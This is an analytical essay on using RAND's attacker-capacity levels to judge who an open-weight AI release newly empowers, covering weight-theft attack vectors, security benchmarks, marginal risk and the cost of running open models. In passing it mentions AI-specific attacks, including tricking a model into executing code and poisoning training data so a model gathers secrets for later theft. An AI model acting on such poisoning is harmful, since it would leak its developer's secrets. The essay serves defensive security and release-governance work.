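# Applying RAND's Operational Capacity Levels to Open-Weight Release Decisions

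## RAND's five levels of attacker capacity

Operational capacity levels are five classes of operation that might steal an artificial intelligence (AI) model, ranked from a lone amateur working for a few days (OC1) to a state's top-priority effort (OC5). *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, defined them so that AI companies could work out how much security a model needs against a given kind of attacker. Researchers and developers have since used the levels, or tiers derived from them, to assess which actors could misuse a model if its developer released the weights. RAND did not design the levels for this purpose, and whether they suit it depends on what they measure.

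The attackers considered here try to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Under closed access, the weights stay with the developer, and people use the model through the developer's service, which lets the developer filter requests, monitor use and ban users. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and people can run the model on their own or rented computers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, points out that this makes misuse harder to monitor. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Nobody can recall copies released this way.

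### The problem of theft

Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, takes a lot of computing power, data and expertise. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights skips all of that. Nevo and colleagues listed only two things a thief would still need: computing power to run the model, which they priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. They also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

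The 2024 report covers little beyond the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It excludes the theft of training data, sabotage, and misuse through the developer's own service. It also excludes models that are already public, since guarding one copy achieves nothing.

RAND defined the levels partly to create a shared vocabulary. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published voluntary policies that tied a model's capabilities to the safeguards around it. Such policies often described the required security by naming the attackers to keep out, but Nevo and colleagues judged that they did not yet contain concrete security plans. A company and a regulator could agree that a model should be safe from "criminals" and mean quite different things.

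### The five definitions

RAND defines each level by comparison. An operation falls under OC2, for instance, if it is roughly comparable to, or less capable than, one competent security professional working for several weeks with a budget of up to $10,000.

| Level and title | People | Expertise | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing infrastructure | Existing access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
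| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outsiders. Insiders have much less money and expertise but significant access to sensitive resources |
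| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in a variety of professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure developed over decades, plus the same kinds of state resources | Access developed over decades |

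The figures are rough upper limits. Nevo and colleagues describe the levels as thresholds along a continuum, not as steps between distinct groups. The levels are unevenly spaced. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. The headcount is one at OC1 and OC2, then grows tenfold at each level.

OC3 and OC4 operations both have a budget of $100,000 per person, although an OC4 operation lasts a year and an OC3 operation only several months. On this scale, an ordinary state operation (OC4) differs from a large criminal gang (OC3) in its larger team, wider mix of professions and state backing. The budgets cover only the specific operation. Anything the attacker built beforehand counts as infrastructure, for which the scale gives no dollar figure.

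### How the levels acquired their content

RAND drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Six were government national security staff who specialise in information security, and six came from the security industry. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Four more were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND developed the five levels by consulting experts, not through a statistical study of past attacks.

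Nevo and colleagues next compiled a list of attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They kept a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. The list came to 38 vectors in nine categories:

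- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- vectors specific to AI, such as tricking a model into executing code
- gaining access to data or networks by difficult means, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

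The attacks range from exploiting a known software flaw that the company hasn't patched to taking over the building by military force.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The researchers showed their draft scores to the experts, took corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The researchers overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's claim.

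Each of these scores describes one operation against one target. The target is assumed to be an average technology company with only widely available security products, not a well-guarded AI laboratory, though if a vector involves defeating a particular defence, the scoring assumes the target has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also takes into account the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. Where a level contains very different actors, the score is for whichever of them is best at that particular attack.

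The scores apply to a single attempt, so they are a poor guide to the risk from many attackers. Nevo and colleagues warn that more attempts raise the chance that at least one works. Even at the bottom of the scale, with a 20 percent chance each, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about two times in three.

A simple count of the scores gives a feel for the scale. Of the 38 vectors, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. By that measure the widest gap lies between OC2 and OC3, between the lone professional and the level that brings in gangs and insiders. Nine vectors remain at 1 for everyone up to OC3 and rise only for states, among them armed break-ins and planting a spy as a job candidate. (The report's own text puts that number at eight, but the printed scores give nine.)

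### From attackers to security levels

The security levels for defenders run from SL1 to SL5 and match the attacker levels by number, so a system at SL3 can likely stop operations up to OC3. Nevo and colleagues gave each security level a benchmark, which lists the measures they estimate to be the minimum for that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

The report initially places a defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers have a feasibility score above 1 for that vector. Bribery, listed as "bribes and cooperation", scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Defences against bribed employees therefore start at SL3, the first benchmark with an insider threat programme. SL3 also requires staff to work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. SL4 adds a more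 advanced programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, though the report calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

| Security level | What the system can do | Some measures that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
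| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | Storage of weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

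Nevo and colleagues started with the rule, then adjusted the benchmarks over repeated rounds with the experts, partly because measures interact and partly because a good defence needs redundancy. They also say the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

These definitions rely heavily on the words "likely" and "plausibly" but don't assign a probability to either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, makes this criticism. The definitions specify the attacker's budget and headcount, but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 60% or 99% of the time. One developer's promise of security "generally aligned with" SL2 is even vaguer.

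Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which takes the term from RAND, sets out requirements that must be started immediately if SL5 is to remain an option by 2028 or 2029.

### What kind of thing a level is

The levels in the table rank operations rather than the people who carry them out. OC1 includes experienced hackers when they send out crude, untargeted attacks in bulk, and OC2 includes capable hacker groups when the target is a low priority for them. The same state can appear at two levels, because the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, and OC5 consists of the handful that such nations care about most. Calling someone "an OC3 actor" is therefore shorthand for the best operation that actor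 would mount against a particular target, and a change of priorities can move the actor up or down without any change in skill.

The titles mislead in a similar way. "Cybercrime syndicates" is meant to give readers an intuition, and Nevo and colleagues state that the definition beneath the title overrides it. A three-person syndicate with $20,000 does not reach the OC3 ceiling just because it is a syndicate. The examples in the definitions also have to be read with a group's resources in mind. OC3 lists well-resourced terrorist organisations, so poorly resourced ones have to be placed by their actual means.

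The levels are also cumulative by definition, so each includes the capacities of all the levels below it. Accordingly, feasibility does not fall as the level rises in any of the 38 rows. This is convenient for defenders, because a system that stops OC4 should also stop OC1 to OC3. But it assumes that attackers differ mainly in how much capacity they have, so that a stronger attacker can do whatever a weaker one can. That seems about right for breaking into a company, since an intelligence agency can send a phishing email as well as any amateur can.

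The scale also simplifies by combining an attacker's funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure into one number. The definitions raise all of these together, so a rich novice or a highly skilled individual with no money has no obvious level. Nevo and colleagues knew this, but companies and policymakers wanted to match rising model capabilities to rising security requirements, and for that they needed some notion of increasingly capable attackers. A single scale makes rough comparison possible. Because the definitions state their assumptions in dollars and weeks, a reader worried about a different kind of attacker can see where that attacker departs from them, pick the level that fits best, and adjust the defences.

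General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues thought this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a company mostly risks its own money. Where a theft could harm society at large, they worried that companies would reach very different ideas of what "secure" means. They also acknowledged that a fixed list can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

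### The mixture inside OC3

The simplification works least well at OC3. This level includes ten-person criminal teams with major attack infrastructure, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, and disgruntled employees who have little money and no hacking team but can already access sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that this group is more diverse than any other. They put these actors together because robust defence against each costs about the same, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes the measures against all of them.

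This works for the defender, who has to keep everyone out anyway, but it makes OC3 a poor description of any particular attacker. Since each score belongs to the most capable actor in the level, the OC3 column combines the gang's skill at finding unknown software flaws (a 4) with whatever advantage an insider has in some other row, and a real operation may not have both. The actors are also grouped because of the cost of defending against them, which doesn't show whether a disgruntled researcher and a terrorist organisation would be equally able to do harm with the model once they had it.

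### Where the experts disagreed

Across all the attack vectors, the experts agreed much more about feasibility for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. Their views differed little on ordinary digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They mostly agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was uncertain.

The experts also disagreed more about defenses at the higher security levels. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

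Secrecy explains some of this. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases would underestimate what states can do. The experts agreed more about the lower levels, which helps anyone applying the scale to open-weight releases, where much of the worry concerns people with modest means. But they agreed only about how well such people break into companies.

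The scores describe feasibility as of 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering (manipulating staff into helping the attacker) and password cracking. Operations at a given level can therefore accomplish more over the years, even if the level's definition stays the same.

### The same levels for a different asset

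RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the levels to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method. It keeps the five OC definitions unchanged and adds a matching set of defences, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). It calls the older defences for weights "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5). A company might protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

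The method was similar, but with a smaller panel of twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remote. The researchers also interviewed eight experts in more depth. The list grew to 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, of which 38 came from the earlier work and six were new. The new ones cover drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, hiring or befriending former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside the building, and using poisoned training data to make a model gather insights for later theft.

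Amateurs look more dangerous when the target is an insight, which can leak through a chat at a party, than when it is a file of several terabytes. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering and software supply chain attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side. In 2024, an attack through outside code in the developer's codebase scored 1 for OC1, while in 2026 software supply chain attacks scored highly at every level. Some of that difference may come from a different panel and scoring method, since the 2026 experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the researchers then converted to a five-point scale. Still, the amateur has several days and $1,000 in both studies, so how much an operation at a given level can achieve depends on the asset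 and on who is guarding it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that stolen weights give the thief a capability to use immediately, without further research. A stolen training recipe is much less useful to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though that person might sell it to someone better equipped. Some insights take few resources to apply. The researchers single out techniques for improving a finished model, which could let a small team or even one person get more out of a base model that is already public. The value of what is stolen therefore depends on the resources of whoever ends up with it, but the OC definitions do not count computing power to run or retrain a model, or skill in machine learning, biology or any other field in which someone might put a model to harmful use.

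## From stealing weights to using them: who is newly empowered

An open-weight release removes the obstacle that RAND designed its levels to measure. RAND's 2024 report excludes published models, saying only that developers should consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access before they publish it. It does not explain how a developer might judge that.

The five levels help a developer work out who could steal the weights. Before publishing them, the developer needs to know who could then do harm that they could not do before. For a stolen model, the two groups are much the same, because the theft is the hard part and whoever manages it can probably do the rest. Once the weights are published, no one needs to steal them, and the remaining limits are people's computing power, specialist skill, materials and motive.

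### Three tests

A release newly empowers an actor if three things are true:

- The actor can run the weights and use them for the harm in question.
- The actor could not have stolen the weights while the developer kept them private.
- The actor had no adequate substitute, such as the developer's own guarded service, an older open model, a model of its own, or human experts.

Running the weights can be difficult even when the download is free. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open weights lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models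 and so has an interest in that conclusion. The reasoning holds for very large models, but much less for models that fit on modest hardware.

RAND's scale applies directly to theft, because a developer can compare an attacker's level with its own security level. For instance, an OC3 group attacking an SL3 system would probably fail.

Substitutes take more work to assess. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines "adequate" relative to a specified capability and period. A weaker model may be adequate for finding software flaws but useless for carrying out a whole intrusion, so the developer has to consider each kind of harm separately. An actor might build a substitute, steal one, distil one by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, buy access through intermediaries or download a rival developer's release.

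The developer's own service can substitute for the weights only if the user can get past its filters. Even then, the developer may notice and ban the account. Human experts are imperfect substitutes too. A hired hacker can turn down a job or report it to the police, and can only work so many hours, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model at once.

An actor can fail these tests and still benefit from a release. If an intelligence agency could have stolen the model with an OC4 operation, publication spares it up to a year of work, up to $10 million and the risk of exposure. The definition covers only people who gain a harmful ability they lacked, so it leaves out those who get it with less time, money or risk.

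### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Discounting what people could already do is the idea behind marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or technologies that already existed, such as web search. The proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), list the six steps of their method:

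1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the risk that the release adds.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse and judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They also expected the risk to change as models improved. Models have since improved. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test in May 2024. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60 percent the following year.

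Marginal risk is an amount of harm, while the three tests identify the people a release newly empowers, so one can be large when the other is small. A release might newly empower thousands of people but add little risk because defenders can easily block their attacks. Another might add a lot of risk without newly empowering anyone, because existing attackers can work faster or without anyone watching.

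Both depend on the baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, defines uplift from misuse relative to a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether to deploy a model, it also considers what other publicly available models can do. A model that helps a novice far more than web search does, but no more than last year's open models, has large uplift against the first baseline and none against the second. The second baseline is more relevant to a release decision, because the older models will remain available even if the new one is withheld. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

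Comparing each model only with the best open model before it can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten successive releases makes a certain attack 5 percent more likely to succeed than the release before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet by the tenth release the attack is about 63 percent more likely to succeed than it was before the first. To catch this, a developer also needs to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

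### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for RAND's budgets. A developer secures a model at SL3 and offers it through a service that reliably refuses harmful requests. Using the weights for a serious attack would cost $20,000. Nobody has a substitute for the model, and actors at each operational capacity level can spend up to the budget RAND assigns to that level.

OC1 has $1,000 and OC2 has $10,000, so neither can afford the attack. OC4 and OC5 can easily afford it, but they could already have stolen the weights, because SL3 would not reliably have kept them out. OC3 has up to $1 million, which is enough for the attack, but would probably have failed to steal the weights. Publishing the model therefore newly empowers only OC3.

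If the cost of the attack fell to $500, OC1 and OC2 could afford it too. Like OC3, they could not have stolen the weights, so they would also be newly empowered by the release. The lower cost alone would add them to this group, with the model's security and the attackers' hacking skill unchanged.

Whether OC4 and OC5 actors have capable models of their own makes no difference at SL3, because they could already have stolen the developer's model, but it matters at higher security levels. At SL5, the developer can plausibly keep states out, so publishing the weights would newly empower any state that lacks a comparable model. The developer doesn't need to count states that already have one as newly empowered at any security level.

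| Security level | Cost of the attack | Do OC4 and OC5 have their own models? | Newly empowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $20,000 | No | OC3 |
| SL3 | $500 | No | OC1, OC2, OC3 |
| SL3 | $500 | Yes | OC1, OC2, OC3 |
| SL5 | $20,000 | No | OC3, OC4, OC5 |
| SL5 | $20,000 | Yes | OC3 |
| SL1 | $500 | No | OC1 |

In the last row, SL1, every actor from OC2 up could have stolen the model, so publication newly empowers only amateurs. This seems to give a developer with poor security a better case for publishing than a careful one. But many of the actors who could have stolen the model have not done so and might never try. A developer should be wary of any argument for publication that gets stronger as its security gets weaker, and it can check for this by repeating the exercise with the security level that the model ought to have.

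The example also treats every OC3 actor as having $1 million, but a disgruntled employee at that level may be no more able to raise $20,000 than an OC2 hacker.

### How long withholding delays each group

Keeping a model private mostly delays others from getting similar capabilities, and yes-or-no tests don't measure that delay. Commey estimates it by assuming that each group of actors acquires a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. RAND's levels can inform an estimate of the rate of theft, but they have little bearing on how soon a group will build its own model or download a competing one.

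Suppose the developer publishes now instead of withholding the model. The expected capability this adds to a group, measured t years later, is

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute by that date.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), publication adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.15 after two. For defenders, it adds 0.50 and 0.25. Opportunistic attackers usually have less access to substitutes than either group. If their rate is close to zero, publication adds nearly 1 to their expected capability at both dates.

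On these assumptions, a longer horizon reduces the importance of the strongest attackers but not of the weakest. This result depends on opportunists having no substitutes. Commey assumes that groups acquire substitutes independently of each other, which rules out any event that supplies all of them at once, such as a rival's open-weight release. If rivals' releases alone let opportunists acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.70, the gain to opportunists after one year falls by half.

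Commey does not conclude that developers should publish whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. A fuller comparison weighs the good defenders do with their extra capability against the harm sophisticated adversaries and opportunists do with theirs, and accounts for the fact that the weights cannot be recalled. Even if a release gives each defender more extra capability than each sophisticated adversary, it could still be a mistake if it equips enough opportunists.

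### From operations to actors

RAND's levels rank operations, so sorting actors into them requires a rule for groups that operate at several levels. Murray and colleagues, who built models of cyber risk for the nonprofit SaferAI, define an OC3 actor as one that would perform operations up to OC3 and none above it, so each actor gets the highest level it can reach.

That rule suits estimates of what an actor could do with published weights. An actor determined to cause a particular harm will put their best people and most of their money into it, so a developer would be unwise to plan for less.

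The highest-level rule works less well for theft. Take a hacker group that can mount OC3 operations but regards an AI company as a low-priority target, worth only an OC2 effort. If the company's security is at SL2, the rule implies that the group could already have stolen the model and so is not newly empowered when the company publishes the weights. In practice, an OC2 attempt would probably have failed, so the rule leaves out an actor that gains a great deal from being able to download the weights without any effort.

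The same problem arises with states, which might never use one of their few OC5 operations to steal a given model. If the developer had SL4 security and a state would have used only an OC4 operation, the theft would probably have failed.

It therefore makes sense to rate an actor separately for using weights and for stealing them. Its highest operational capacity level is a reasonable guide to what it could do with the weights, but the operation it would actually mount against the developer is a better guide to the risk of theft.

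### Google DeepMind's argument about OC3

Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in an argument about security that has quite different implications for publishing weights. Its policy sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

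Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security level 2 for such a model, meaning the goals and principles of RAND's SL2, not the specific measures in RAND's benchmark. Google accepts that theft or a leak could be highly damaging, because defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build. But it argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would probably gain the most are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3 groups.

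An example with invented numbers shows why this can justify modest security. Suppose low-resourced actors would do 10 units of harm with the weights but have a 2 percent chance of stealing them. Well-resourced actors have a 30 percent chance but would do only 1 extra unit of harm, since they already have experts and laboratories. The expected harm is 0.2 units from the first group and 0.3 from the second, or 0.5 in total. Expensive security could reduce that total, but the total is small to begin with.

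If the developer publishes, both groups are certain to have the weights, and the expected harm rises to 11 units, 22 times as much. Almost all of that harm comes from the people the security argument could safely ignore. If, as Google assumes, these actors gain the most and are bad at stealing weights, they nearly meet the definition of newly empowered. They could not have stolen the weights, so they qualify if they can run the model and had no substitute for it.

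Someone who accepts Google's premise can still defend publication on those two points. An equally helpful open model may already be available, or the model may be too large for low-resourced actors to run, as Tse and colleagues suggest is the case at the frontier. Their view is compatible with Google's, since the people who would gain most from a model may be unable to afford to run it. But a developer who publishes on the second point is relying on the cost of running the model staying high.

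Insiders are the clearest counterexample to the security argument, since an employee with little money can still be an OC3 threat. Low-resourced actors could also get the weights without stealing them if a capable thief, such as a criminal gang with no interest in biology, sold them or posted them online. Zhang raises a more basic problem with developers' safety policies, which often call attackers "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining what the terms entail. Only OC3 comes with a budget, so it is hard to check whether "low to medium resourced" actors fall below it.

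Version 3.1, published in April 2026, addresses part of this. It raises the recommended standard for the CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation thresholds from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+". The new standard builds on RAND's SL2 and adds measures against the kinds of attacker in OC3, namely insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

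However, Google kept the OC3 argument almost word for word. Beside the CBRN threshold, it still explains that the actors who gain the most are unlikely to threaten theft at that level, yet the security standard next to it now includes protection against attackers of that kind. The two are consistent if Google is concerned that an insider or a gang might leak the weights to others, and the explanation does mention leaks. But the OC3 argument no longer gives much reason for choosing level 2+ in particular. At most, it explains why Google does not recommend a stronger standard. A researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI welcomed the higher standard in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, saying that people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk for frontier AI companies.

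Google also added an earlier CBRN warning threshold in version 3.1, for models that could help the same low- to medium-resourced actors cause significant but not severe harm. It did not attach a security level to this threshold, so the policy's security recommendations still start at the higher one.

Google relies on the OC3 argument only in some cases. For cyberattacks, it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model, but defends the modest standard by arguing that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost, it recommends level 4, out of concern that an actor with enough computing power could turn the stolen model into much more powerful ones. A release would newly empower different people in each case, even if the security levels were identical.

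Both versions of the policy let Google accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Version 3.0 gives this as one example of when a risk would be acceptable, whereas version 3.1 drops the words "for example" and also requires Google to find the remaining risk from external deployment acceptable. That second condition is hard to meet for open weights, because Google notes that releasing them may let people remove the safeguards. The clause on open release does not specify which actors' gains should count as risks, although the OC3 argument a few pages later is an obvious place to start.

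## Budget: what money buys once the weights are free

RAND's budgets cover only stealing the weights, which is unnecessary after an open-weight release. The attacker can instead spend all the money on running the model, adapting it and carrying out the harmful project. OC1's $1,000 goes much further on some of these than on others.

### The price of a token

At RAND's 2024 estimate of just under $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, the OC1 budget buys 200 million tokens, which is about 150 million words. (RAND also gives the price as "roughly $0.0065 per word", but this has to mean per thousand words, given its own ratio of four tokens to three words.) The OC2 budget buys 2 billion tokens and the OC3 budget 200 billion.

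Providers now usually charge separate rates for input (the text a model reads), output (the text it writes), and cached input (text it has already read and the provider has stored). The cached rate is much lower, and it matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, and twice as much at peak hours (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 for output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).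 Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a 90 percent discount for cached input and an average cost of $2.11 per task in the firm's general benchmark.

A real agent run shows how much the cached rate matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that a run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). DeepSeek at one stage charged $0.435 per million tokens for new input, $0.87 for output and less than half a cent for cached input. At those rates, the run could only have cost $1.19 if 98 or 99 percent of the tokens were cached.

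The last column of the table shows what the same kind of run would cost at later rates. The estimate assumes 98.5 percent cached input, 1 percent new input and 0.5 percent output, a mix that gives a cost close to AISI's figure at the old prices.

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Output tokens for $1,000 | Agent run of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
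| RAND's 2024 estimate | $5 | $5 | $5 | 200 million | $500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 1.67 billion | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | 505 million | $3.82 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 100 million | $26.70 |

Output from Kimi K3.1 Pro costs twice RAND's figure, so an OC1 attacker who uses the best open model to write a lot of text gets less for the money than RAND's estimate implied. But long agent runs cost about a twentieth of what they would at RAND's flat rate, even with the most expensive model in the table.

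Prices also go up. At the V4-Pro rates in the table, which come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the run that AISI priced at $1.19 would cost over three times as much off-peak and more than six times as much at peak. Prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, can change within days. *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (overfeed.news, 2026) records that the output price of V4.1 Flash jumped from about $0.11 to $0.50 on 17 November 2026, then changed five more times by 26 November, when it reached $0.60. A developer who uses one week's prices to judge an attack too expensive for OC1 may be wrong the next week. Even after these increases, though, a single run would cost far less than $1,000.

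### Hosts, rented machines and owned ones

Those prices are for using someone else's computers and don't cover running a very large model privately. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and AMD gives its download size as about 1.56 terabytes. Only about 104 billion parameters are used for each token, which limits the computation needed, but the machine has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory.

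*What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), written for the cloud company DigitalOcean, estimates the hardware the model requires. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at the precision Moonshot chose, and serving a single user takes about 1.5 terabytes in all. That would require 19 Nvidia H100s, which are older graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models. With newer GPUs, the practical minimum is eight. The cheapest suitable machine rents for about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month.

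At $38 an hour, OC1's $1,000 buys 26 hours, OC2's $10,000 buys 11 days, and OC3's $1 million buys three years. That rate is for a reserved machine, so a short rental may well cost more. Nvidia's equivalent chip, the B300, rented for $10.85 per GPU-hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight of them cost about $87 an hour. At that rate, OC1's budget buys less than 12 hours and OC2's buys about five days.

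Neither an OC1 nor an OC2 actor could afford to buy the machine. Renting it for a single month costs almost three times the entire OC2 budget, and buying it would cost more. An OC3 group could probably buy one, but it has little reason to when it can rent one for months and then end the rental.

Most people would not rent a whole machine either. Dugan calculates that paying a host by the token is about 40 times cheaper for one heavy user. Renting breaks even only at around 700 output tokens per second, day and night, which is more than a single conversation can produce. An attacker running many agents at once can reach that rate, because the machine can serve at least 40 requests in parallel, which at 20 tokens per second each comes to 800. An attacker who keeps the machine busy therefore pays almost nothing extra to run the model privately.

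Third-party hosts are the cheapest option. A host can refuse a request or close an account, just as a developer can under closed access, but the developer cannot make it do so. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) counted 31 hosts for that model in October, so a user banned by one can try another. Dugan notes that many hosts do not store what users send them, and a user who trusts none of them can pay the surcharge instead.

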